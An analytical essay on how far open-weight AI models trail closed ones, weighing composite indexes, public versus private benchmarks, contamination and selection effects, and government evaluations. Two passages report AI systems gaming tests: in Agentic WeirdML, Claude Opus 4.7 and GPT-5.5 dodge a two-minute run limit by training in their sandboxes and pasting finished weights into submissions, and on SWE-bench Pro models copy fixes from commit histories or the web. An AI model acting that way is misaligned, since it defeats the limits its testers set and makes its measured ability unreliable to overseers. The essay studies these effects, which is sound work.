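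In their account, each era begins with a closed developer in the lead, and open-weight developers then work out how that developer did it. They find that the time needed to match an era's first closed model halves from one era to the next.

Tests for the early-scaling era covered school mathematics, short programs, trivia and general knowledge. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, while Llama-2-70B, the first serious open-weight challenger, scored 39.9. Llama 3.1 405B closed that gap in July 2024 with a score of 86. In the reasoning era, R1-0528 matched o1-preview 8.5 months later. Tests for the current agentic era cover command-line work, web research, customer-service tasks and software engineering. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

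The strengths of this approach are that the researchers ran most of the tests themselves under matched conditions and chose newer tests for the agentic era to limit memorisation. The halving is much less secure because it rests on three data points, each of which depends on which closed model the time is measured from.

The first era, counted to Llama 3.1 405B, lasted either 20 months or 13, because Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 Turbo to November 2022 in one edition of its tables and June 2023 in another. With 20 months, the lengths of the three eras are 20, 8.5 and 4.8 months, which is close to halving twice. With 13 months, and GPT-5.2 as the first model of the agentic era, they are 13, 8.5 and 6 months, a fall of about a third each time.

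There is a good case for starting the era with GPT-5.2, which came out only 17 days after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the researchers' own tests. They start it with Opus 4.5 because users found that model more reliable, which is a sensible reason, but their composite does not measure it. DeepSeek-V3 is an awkward case in the first era because it matched GPT-4o 7.5 months after GPT-4o's release, faster than the catch-up in the reasoning era that followed. It came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o, which the researchers count as a match.

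The ECI doesn't show the halving either. On that index, R1 passed o1-preview 130 days after o1-preview's release, and GLM-5.1 passed Opus 4.5 after 134 days. No open-weight model passed GPT-5.2 until Kimi K3's weights came out, 228 days after GPT-5.2's release. By this measure, catching up took at least as long in the agentic era as in the reasoning era.

Even if the catch-up time has halved, closed developers have typically released two or three more models by the time open-weight developers match the first model of each era. Cloutier and colleagues report that the frontier developers released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. Dividing their catch-up estimates by these intervals gives about 2.8 closed releases in the first era (counting from November 2022), 2.2 in the second, and 2.9 or 3.7 in the third.

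## Private tests against public benchmarks

Composite indexes combine public tests with private ones, whose questions are secret, so a single score can't show whether open-weight models do worse on questions their developers have never seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a study that Ihle announced in late May 2026, examines nine public and eight private benchmarks separately. It covers about 110 cases in which an open-weight model reached a score that a closed model had reached earlier. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and have grown since.

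The researchers suspect that open-weight developers leave some test questions in their training data, train their models specifically to do well on the tests, or both. If so, public benchmarks make open-weight models look almost twice as close to the frontier as they are. The data are consistent with this, but also with several more innocent explanations.

### Starting and stopping the clocks

The method treats one benchmark at a time. ARC-AGI-2, the second edition of the coloured-grid puzzles, is a convenient example because a reader asked Ihle in the comments what would happen if DeepSeek's V4 Pro officially scored 40% on it.

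1. The researchers mark a series of scores as thresholds. On most benchmarks these are 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. On ARC-AGI-2 they set them closer together, because several models had scored within a narrow range.
2. For each threshold, a clock starts when a closed developer releases the first model to reach it. On ARC-AGI-2, Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro had started some clocks in the summer of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Deep Think and Claude Opus 4.5 had started others that November.
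3. The clock stops when the first open-weight model reaches the same threshold. V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026, so a score of 40% would have stopped several clocks at once, at about five months for the three November models and eight to nine months for the older one.
4. If the same pair of models accounts for several thresholds on a benchmark, only one of them counts.
5. The researchers reject a data point if a major model that the benchmark's owner never tested would probably have changed the gap significantly. For V4 Pro, the obvious worry was GLM-5.1, which Z.ai had released 17 days earlier. Ihle said he would probably accept the points anyway, at least for the highest thresholds.
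6. Each accepted point goes on the chart at the release date of the open-weight model. A smoothed curve then runs through the points, with a 90% band that comes from redrawing the data at random.

Claude Opus 4.7, a closed Anthropic model, first decided which points to accept or reject and wrote nearly all of the code. The researchers later accepted some of the points it had rejected, but they didn't reject any it had accepted. They published the reasons with the data so that anyone can check them, though another judge would probably have kept a somewhat different set of points.

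The V4 Pro example also shows that this method gives longer lags than the release-day counts of the composite indexes. The four points would average about six months, although the closed frontier had first passed 40% only five months earlier. Another point on the chart puts Kimi K2.5 ten months behind. The same reader questioned this because, by their reckoning, its ARC-AGI-2 score was less than ten months old. Ihle replied that the model itself was less than ten months behind, but it had closed a gap that had been open for ten months, and the method counts every gap that a new model closes.

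This makes the study's summary slightly wrong. It describes the best open-weight models as roughly matching the best closed models from 8 to 10 months earlier, but its figures measure how long each gap lasted before an open-weight model closed it. When an open-weight model is released, Raschka counts only the newest gap it closes, so his lags would be shorter even on the same tests. This difference in method affects public and private benchmarks alike, so it can't explain why the private lag is longer.

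### The seventeen benchmarks

The researchers also checked who had produced each score, using Claude Opus 4.7 to do the research and write up the results. They wanted one independent tester to have run every model under comparable settings, but only six benchmarks fully met that standard.

| Benchmark | Questions | Who produced the scores | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond; MATH Level 5; OTIS Mock AIME (practice versions of the AIME) | Public | Epoch AI | Yes |
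| GSM8K (school arithmetic); MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | Public | Mostly the models' own developers | No |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU); Terminal-Bench | Public | Outside submissions, plus the MMLU-Pro team's own runs | No |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | Public | Aider and outside submissions | Mostly |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Public | The official testers, plus public or self-reported scores for five Chinese models | Mostly |
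| WeirdML (machine-learning tasks); SimpleBench; METR time horizons | Private | One independent tester each | Yes |
| FrontierMath; FrontierMath Tier 4 | Private | Epoch AI | Mostly; OpenAI has access to most problems |
| ARC-AGI; ARC-AGI-2 | Private | ARC Prize Foundation | Mostly; the questions pass through commercial interfaces |
| FictionLiveBench (long stories) | Private | The website fiction.live | Mostly; the grading method is undocumented |

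Four of the nine public benchmarks fail the test outright, and none of the eight private ones does. Developers tend to report their own models' scores under favourable settings, and on Humanity's Last Exam, every open-weight score that ended a lag measurement was self-reported. Favourable settings could shorten the measured lag on public benchmarks even if no test questions had appeared in training data. Comparing the three clean public benchmarks with the three clean private ones would remove this problem. The published data should make that possible, though few data points would remain on each side.

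### WeirdML

Ihle's own benchmark, WeirdML, is among the cleanest private tests. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems. In one task, the data are sets of 512 points on a plane. Some points trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star at a random position, angle and size, and the rest are noise. The model must write a program that learns to tell the five shapes apart. The program has two minutes to run on one graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, and the model then receives the program's accuracy and any error messages. The model can submit up to five programs, and the best one counts.

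According to the benchmark's web page, *WeirdML*, most models get at least five such runs on each task, and the final score is the average over 17 tasks. Ihle has publicly described the six oldest tasks as examples but revealed only the names of the newer ones. A developer could train on machine-learning problems in general, but would struggle to train on these tasks.

In the summer of 2025, Ihle compared open-weight and closed models on WeirdML, going back to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, first doing so with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-R1 did not catch up with o1-preview, and the improved R1-0528 still fell short of o1. Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 then roughly matched DeepSeek. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open-weight model had caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models on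 this test. On the public AIME and MATH-500 tests, R1 had passed o1-preview 130 days after o1-preview's release.

Open-weight models have since reached about o1's level. According to the website Aigazine, Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, has an accuracy of 42.1%, second among open-weight models to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In early 2026 Ihle described a small commercial model's score of 43.2% as comparable to o1. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, about eight months after the full o1. That lag agrees with the study's private estimate, although Aigazine is a weak source and "comparable" could cover a difference of several points.

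Closed models had moved well ahead by then. The best had passed 55% by mid-2025, and GPT-5.3 scored 79.3% in early 2026. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts such scores into time horizons like METR's, measured in hours of human work. It estimates 6.2 hours for o1-preview, 14.5 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The estimated horizon of the best closed models doubled about every 4.8 months, so an eight-month lag corresponds to about a threefold difference in task length.

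The hour estimates are uncertain because Ihle had no human timings. He asked four language models to estimate how long a typical researcher would need. For the three tasks he also estimated himself, his figures were an eighth to a third of the models'. Adjusting for this shortens all the horizons but changes the doubling time only to 5.7 months.

A newer version of the test doesn't extend the comparison between open and closed models, because *Agentic WeirdML* reports on two closed ones, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Working in their own sandboxes, both got around the two-minute limit by training a model there and pasting the finished weights into the submission. Opus did this on five of the 17 tasks and GPT-5.5 on four, mostly without beating the best earlier scores.

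### Tuning or a different kind of test

WeirdML shows that a model can match o1-preview on public mathematics benchmarks and still trail it on private machine-learning tasks. It doesn't show that the gap exists because the tasks are private. The two tests also require different skills, and R1's training would help it on AIME even if DeepSeek had never seen the questions.

To isolate the effect of public questions, a tester needs two versions of the same test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the inflation of a model $m$'s score as

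$$\text{inflation gap}(m)=\text{score}(m,\text{public})-\text{score}(m,\text{matched control})$$

The strongest control is a private mirror, a set of unreleased tasks collected by the same procedure as the public ones. Even then, the tester has to run both sets several times because scores vary from run to run, and any remaining difference in difficulty can account for part of the gap. Ihle's study compares GPQA's science questions with ARC-AGI's grid puzzles, which are not matched for subject or difficulty.

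Two other benchmarks come closer to a fair test, because each has a public and a private part. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) measures how well models use software tools, with 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Most models scored higher on the public half. If open-weight developers tuned their models harder than closed developers did, their models should have lost the most on the private half, but they lost less than any of the three closed developers' models:

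| Models | Average drop from public to private tasks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.4 points |
| Google | 5.2 points |
| Anthropic | 4.8 points |
| Open-source models | 3.8 points |
| Kimi K2.5 alone | −0.8 points (it did better on the private tasks) |

*MCP-Atlas* treats these differences as a signal worth watching and not as evidence of contamination, since the comparison includes few models.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that each draw on several kinds of thinking, estimated ability separately from its public and private questions for 47 combinations of model and settings. The two estimates had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public questions.

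Both results weaken the idea that open-weight models do worse whenever the questions are secret, but they are less informative about older tests. Developers probably had little time to tune to the public parts of these two benchmarks, whereas GPQA and MATH questions had been available for years. Tuning, which takes repeated use of a test, could still account for part of Ihle's public-private difference.

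The choice of subjects probably accounts for another part. When the researchers sorted their benchmarks into four categories, reasoning clearly had the largest gap. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the data can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of the subject. The researchers thought secrecy mattered more, but said they had too little data to conclude much about the categories.

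*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) shows how this could happen without any leak by simulating developers who steer their research towards the skills that benchmarks reward. Public tests in the simulation give reasoning a weight of about 0.26 and knowledge about 0.16, so the developers' models end up better at reasoning than at knowledge. When private questions weight the skills differently, results shift in a different direction on each benchmark, and the pattern fits the change in weights better than it fits reporting delays or random noise. A simulation can't establish what real developers did, but it shows that a private test may produce a different gap because it rewards other skills. Lambert (2026), who writes the Interconnects newsletter, similarly objects that treating the gap as a single "distance" hides which capabilities the models are covering.

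Some private questions may also have reached closed developers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its test puzzles off the web, but it sends them to closed models through the developers' own interfaces and to open-weight models through other hosts. Any leak would raise closed scores and lengthen the private lag by making it start earlier. These benchmarks make up four of the eight private tests. The study raises the problem of commercial interfaces only for ARC-AGI, but the same risk applies whenever a closed model is tested through its developer's interface, unless the developer has agreed not to keep the questions.

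Missing tests are a further problem, which readers raised in the comments. One pointed out that METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025, when it found that Kimi K2 could complete 58-minute tasks half the time. That was on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which implies a lag of more than eight months. METR had not tested any of the stronger Chinese models that followed. If a tester skips an open-weight model that has caught up, the measured lag keeps growing until a later one is tested. The rejection rule should remove the worst of these cases, but it relies on a guess about how an untested model would have scored.

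DeepSeek's V4 Pro is the clearest example. The same reader noted that it had scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2 when CAISI tested it. CAISI's scores for closed models were about six points below the official ones (63% against about 69% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 79% against 85% for GPT-5.5), so V4 Pro might have scored a little over 50% officially. Ihle declined to use the figure because CAISI's settings differed. But he had expected V4 to shorten the gap more than it did, and he accepted that scores like this could change the results. They would have added gaps of about five months, by the earlier arithmetic, to a private-test average of 8 to 10 months.

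Two known biases would also lengthen the private lag: faulty third-party hosting, and the advantage that closed models get from lucky first scores because they are tested more. Except for leaks of public questions, all of these explanations make the private lag too long or the public lag too short for reasons unrelated to cheating. The difference between the two sets of benchmarks is probably real, but deliberate tuning by developers may account for little of it.

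The researchers speculate that the lag is even longer on real work, because large closed developers have more varied data, more business customers and less need to chase benchmark scores. One commenter, who used both Claude Opus 4.6 and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, replied in effect that a longer lag may not matter to everyone. An open-weight model at the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be good enough for an experienced programmer who wants to keep reading the code, even if the best models are far better.

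### Whether the gap has grown since R1

The public and private curves both reach their lowest point around January 2025 and then rise. The researchers take this as a sign that the trend is real, since the two sets of benchmarks share no tests. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same models determine the dates in both. Many of the measured gaps begin with OpenAI's o1-preview, and many of those end with R1, 4.3 months later.

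The rule for dating the points can also produce a dip after any sudden advance. Suppose a closed model crosses ten thresholds on one day, and open-weight models match five of them after four months and the other five after twelve. The chart will show a lag of four months in month 4 and twelve months in month 12. A reader would conclude that the lag had tripled, although there was only one advance, which took eight months on average to match. The release of o1-preview was such an advance. R1 matched it quickly on some tests, but on WeirdML open-weight models still trailed after eleven months, so any eventual match there appears on the chart as a long lag at a later date.

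A similar analysis in June 2026 found that the lag was not growing. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) used 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis to measure, for each month, how much earlier closed models had reached the open-weight level. On the company's main index, the lag had shrunk since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not trust that forecast. Averaged over all 18 benchmarks, the lag had stayed almost flat throughout the period, at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the related Progress Index.

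The composite indexes also show different trends since R1. Even on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the lag has grown, the lags of 2026 look similar to those of mid-2025. The evidence best supports the reading that R1 caught up unusually quickly and the lag then returned to a more ordinary length. More evidence is needed to show that the lag has widened steadily since January 2025, especially as Ihle's private-test data points are few and uneven in quality.

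Ihle's data also stop about two months before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full threshold analysis since. But several assessments of K3 show the same pattern of strong scores on popular tests and weaker results elsewhere. The Decoder reported that K3 came close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind frontier models in mathematics and in an independent British test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

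The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six months. K3's scores all came from runs at maximum reasoning effort, which typically used far more tokens than Fable or Sol did on similar tests. Thezvi thought K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. The lag was shorter than before, but thezvi added that closed developers now achieve more in each month.

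Later tests of cyber skills gave a similar figure for another open-weight model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber-only version of Epoch AI's index, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model. The 6-7 month gap is two or three months longer than Epoch AI's average for all subjects. The subject, the tests or closed developers' faster progress in cyber skills could explain the extra months, which are fewer than the difference Ihle found between private and public benchmarks.

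## Experiments on contamination and tuning to the test

In Ihle's study, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months more on private benchmarks than on public ones. The researchers suspected leaked questions, training for the tests, or both, and experiments can check parts of that suspicion. Three separate faults can raise a public score without raising the underlying ability, and each needs its own detection method.

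The simplest problem is leakage, where test questions, often with their answers, appear in the training data and the model recalls them. A tester can check for this by giving the model part of a question and seeing whether it supplies the rest, or by comparing its scores on old questions with its scores on questions written after its training ended.

Imitation training means training a model on thousands of problems that closely resemble the test. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A model that has seen three questions in the style of GSM8K may still have to work out the fourth, but after 10,000 it can solve the next one by habit. New questions in the same style can't reveal this, because the habit works on them too, so the tester has to change the form of the task.

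Selection happens when a developer tries many versions of a model on a test and publishes only the best score. Some of that score is luck and won't carry over to new questions. Outsiders rarely see the discarded versions, so they need the test operator's records to detect selection.

### Contests newer than the model

MathArena, a testing platform from ETH Zurich and the INSAIT institute in Sofia, runs models on new mathematics contests soon after they take place. Its report *Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026) includes AIME and the Harvard-MIT contest HMMT, both from February 2026, and the March 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for full proofs. Its final-answer category combines the two February contests with two sets of very hard problems from 2025 contests, which could have been in the models' training data. In that category, DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 76.1%, close to the closed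 model Claude Opus 4.6 (78.3%) but well below GPT-5.5 (92.3%). On USAMO, V4-Pro scored 60.7%, ahead of Opus 4.6 (47.0%) but far behind GPT-5.5 (98.2%).

The USAMO problems were new in March, so memory of older contests can't explain those scores. V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 both came out in late April, after the olympiad, so the problems could have leaked into the last weeks of either model's training, though that seems unlikely.

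A stricter check is to test models much older than the exam. *Seirênes* (2026), which trains small open-weight models by reinforcement learning, tested them on AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026. The training raised the AIME 2026 score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba released in September 2024, from 5.3% to 17.8%. The scores are low, but the gain can't come from remembered questions. The paper doesn't claim this for AIME 2024, because that exam may overlap with public collections of contest problems used in its training set. Test questions can thus leak in during reinforcement learning, even if the model's original training text was clean.

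A lower score on a new contest isn't proof of memorisation either. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested one model, with a training cutoff of July 2024, on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and then on AIME 2025. The model solved 58.5% of the old problems and 36.7% of the new ones. The main difference was that it finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the old problems but only 36.7% of the new ones. It correctly solved all 11 of the new problems it finished.

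On the old problems it did not finish, the model still gave the right answer 6.6% of the time, which the paper attributes to partial memory. That adds about 2.5 points to the old score, out of a 22-point difference. Memory may have contributed more, because a model could be more likely to finish a problem it has seen before. The 2025 exam may also have been harder.

In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) adjusted for exam difficulty by using human contestants' results to estimate what score on the 2024 exam would match a model's score on the 2025 one. Many models beat that estimate on AIME 2024, often by 10 to 20%, and QwQ-32B-Preview beat it by about 40%. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, which is less famous and probably appears in fewer training sets.

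The next table compares the AIME 2024 scores that developers reported with MathArena's own AIME 2025 runs. All six models came out before the 2025 exam.

| Model | Access | AIME 2024, as reported | AIME 2025, MathArena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Closed | 79.2 | 81.7 (medium effort) | +2.5 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 9.3 | 11.7 | +2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 16.0 | 3.3 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 79.8 | 70.0 | −9.8 |
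| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Open-weight | 72.6 | 60.0 | −12.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Open-weight | 50.0 | 33.3 | −16.7 |

All three open-weight models fell by about 10 points or more, and both OpenAI models rose slightly. This is the best evidence here that open-weight models gained more from contamination, but it is weak. The two columns come from different testers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as far as the open-weight models did. Different cutoff dates could also explain the pattern, even if all the developers took equal care to avoid contamination. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the cutoff for R1's base model, five months after the 2024 exam, while a model with a cutoff before the exam could not have had it in its original training text.

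The scores are also noisy. MathArena averages four attempts at each of the 30 problems in a year's two AIME sessions, but its 95% margin is still about 8 points for R1 and 7 for o1. Single runs are noisier, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods for small models, notes that two runs can differ by as much as 15 points. Even a new contest can include problems similar to ones already online, as Balunovic and colleagues found for 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, mostly the easier ones.

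LiveCodeBench dates its programming problems, which allows the same check. *SOD* (2026) describes a version with 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. DeepSeek compared R1 with o1 on problems from August 2024 onwards, after the cutoff of R1's base model. R1's 2.5-point lead over o1 on these problems is therefore less suspect than its lead on AIME 2024.

### Proofs instead of answers

Reasoning models train mostly on problems whose answers a program can check, and AIME problems have the same format. The USAMO is also a math contest, but it asks for proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 of the best reasoning models of the time on the 2025 USAMO, and the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%.

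Balunovic and colleagues repeated the exercise with the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose the best one, which human experts then graded.

| Model | Average on four final-answer contests | Olympiad proofs (of 42 points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.3% | 16.0 (38%) |
| Grok 4 | 90.4% | 5.0 (12%) |
| o3 | 85.3% | 7.0 (17%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.9% | 2.9 (7%) |

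R1-0528, the open-weight model, came last, but every closed model's score also fell sharply. Olympiad problems are harder as well as different, so the drop reflects both difficulty and over-specialised training. If training that imitates final-answer contests is part of the cause, closed developers did it too. The low scores didn't last, as GPT-5.4 reached 95% on USAMO a year after the best model had scored below 5%.

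### Completing half a question

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence of leaked questions. They cut mathematics problems short and had models continue the text. One MATH-500 problem asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. From the first few words, which mention neither 2²⁴ nor powers, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and gave the right answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B invented a different question and got it wrong.

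The researchers repeated this on several tests. The figures below are the percentage of problems for which a model given the first 60% reproduced the remaining 40% exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When shown the first 80% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 56.7% of the AIME 2024 problems but 16.7% of the AIME 2025 problems. Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, before the AIME 2025 problems existed, so the 2025 result is a control that shows how often the model could complete a problem by guessing.

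Qwen also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly after seeing only 60% of each question, against 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. Qwen could probably have solved many of the MATH-500 problems without remembering them, so subtracting 53.6 points from its MATH-500 score would overcorrect for contamination.

Wu and colleagues then examined an earlier finding that reinforcement learning seemed to improve Qwen2.5's mathematics even when the rewards were random. They reproduced the effect on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found little or no benefit for Llama. Much of the apparent gain was an artefact of prompting, because the official chat format lowers the untrained Qwen model's score and the training mostly adapted the model to that format.

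They trace the rest to the clipping rule in GRPO, the algorithm that also trained R1. Suppose the rule stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by 20%, and starts pulling it back beyond that point. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 to be pulled back, which is impossible, so random rewards push it upwards on average. A token at 0.5 hits the limits at 0.4 and 0.6 and stays roughly where it was. Random rewards therefore strengthen what the model has already partly memorized.

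To check for contamination, the researchers generated arithmetic problems at random, so that no training text could contain them. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these problems. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded as the problems got longer, and inverted rewards destroyed its performance.

Qwen and Llama are both open-weight families, so the contrast between them is evidence about Alibaba's training data, not about open-weight models in general. It also matters for some of DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, which are built on Qwen models and may have inherited what those models had memorised.

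### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

The 2026 evidence on programming tests mostly concerns closed models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) called the test "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, all closed models, had memorised some of the original fixes.

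In the audit, OpenAI also found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, according to the blog Useful Machines. Some tests rejected correct solutions. Such faults lower scores, while memorised fixes raise them, so the net error for any one model is unknown.

The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to retire the test, because contamination can make rivals look better, especially open-source models. That is a fair reason to question OpenAI's motive, but it isn't evidence that those rivals had memorised more.

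SWE-bench Pro did not last long as the replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then reviewed the tasks, found about 30% of them faulty and withdrew its recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In a separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a user judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, partly because some tests pass only if the code uses the exact class names the original programmers chose. If about 30% of the tasks can't be solved fairly, scores far above 70% are suspicious, though some models may pass faulty tasks by guessing.

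Some models found the answers during the test. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro because models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, and in June 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, measured the effect. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog reporting second-hand, says that 63% of the successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, a leading closed model, had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The fault is in the test harness rather than the training data, but it still inflates scores.

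### The Arena and its private variants

Selection is easiest to study on the voting site Chatbot Arena, because its organisers hold the records. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data from 2 million head-to-head comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

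If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the top variant's lead would be genuine.

Meta publishes its weights, but Singh and colleagues also name Google, OpenAI and Amazon among the main beneficiaries of private testing. Closed models also appeared in more Arena comparisons, and their developers received 61.4% of the resulting data, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. In a controlled experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

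Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose open-weight models compete on the site. If their findings are right, the Arena on balance makes open-weight models look further behind than they are. It also measures something narrower than ability. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards reward answers that persuade typical users.

### Converting points into months

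An inflated score shortens the measured lag by an amount that depends on how fast the closed frontier is rising. If the open-weight score is too high by $I_{\text{open}}$ points, the closed scores by $I_{\text{closed}}$, and the closed frontier gains $g$ points a month, then

$$\text{months of false catch-up}=\frac{I_{\text{open}}-I_{\text{closed}}}{g}$$

MathArena's best average score rose from 45% to 84% in the year to spring 2026, or 3.25 points a month. DeepSeek's V4-Pro came out within a day of GPT-5.5, and its average was 20 points lower, which at that rate put it about 6.2 months behind. If leaked questions had raised V4-Pro's score by 10 points without affecting the closed models' scores, the gap would have shrunk to 10 points and the estimated lag to 3.1 months, with no gain in ability.

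| False points in the open-weight score | Frontier gains 7.1 points a month (SWE-bench Pro) | 3.25 points a month (MathArena) | 1 point a month (invented, for a nearly saturated test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 months | 1.5 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 1.4 months | 3.1 months | 10 months |
| 15 | 2.1 months | 4.6 months | 15 months |

The same inflation distorts estimates of the lag most on old tests where the best closed models' scores have almost stopped rising, and the questions on those tests have also had the longest time to leak. Inflated scores for closed models make open-weight models look further behind. If an open-weight model had gained nothing from looking up answers on SWE-bench Pro, the 14.1 points Opus 4.8 gained that way would have made the open-weight model look about two months further behind than it was.

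Scores rise in jumps as new models are released, so a few points can change the lag more than the formula suggests. QwQ-32B-Preview beat o1-preview on AIME 2024 by 5.4 points, which is less than two of the 30 problems. If QwQ got just two of its 15 correct answers from memory and o1-preview got none that way, then R1 was the first open-weight model to match o1-preview in contest mathematics, and the lag was 130 days rather than 76.

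Leaks and tuning could in principle explain the whole four-month or so difference between Ihle's public and private lags. At MathArena's pace, that would take 13 points of net inflation across the public tests. R1 led o1 by 0.6 points on AIME 2024 but trailed it by 11.7 in MathArena's AIME 2025 run, a swing close to that size. But the margin of error on the deficit is about 11 points, and Ihle's nine public benchmarks include only practice versions of AIME. Nobody has measured net inflation on the other eight, so contamination could account for most of the four months or very little.

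None of these experiments shows that contamination or tuning to the test explains all of a model's gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised much of MATH-500, but it still learned from correct rewards on new arithmetic problems, where Llama 3.1 improved less. R1 lost about 10 points between the two AIME exams, but it still solved 70% of a contest held after its release, six times as many problems as GPT-4o.

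## Government evaluations of open-weight models

Outsiders can't see a developer's training data, so they can only guess how much leaked questions have shortened the measured lag. Government evaluators avoid part of the problem by writing some tests themselves, keeping a few of them secret and running every model under the same conditions. CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, has done this for general ability and cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published estimates only for cybersecurity. Their estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about four to eight months.

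### How CAISI measures the lag

CAISI commits to a set of tests before seeing any results, so that it can't pick the ones that suit a conclusion. For DeepSeek's V4 Pro it used nine benchmarks in five areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine were not public: the ARC Prize Foundation's unpublished ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and PortBench, CAISI's own benchmark, in which a model must rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language.

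CAISI downloads open weights and runs them on rented Nvidia chips, which removes the risk of a faulty third-party host. It uses the developer's recommended settings and maximum thinking. It checked its installation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by reproducing the company's published GPQA Diamond score.

On long tasks, every model uses the same simple harness and has the same token cap, which is 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-bench Verified and one million for PortBench and the cyber test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the weights: output tokens count in full, unique input tokens at 23%, and total input, including everything the model re-reads, at 2%. A model that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 tokens of new material, and reaches 10 million total input tokens as it re-reads its growing record would use 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000 weighted tokens, nearly all of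 its SWE-bench allowance.

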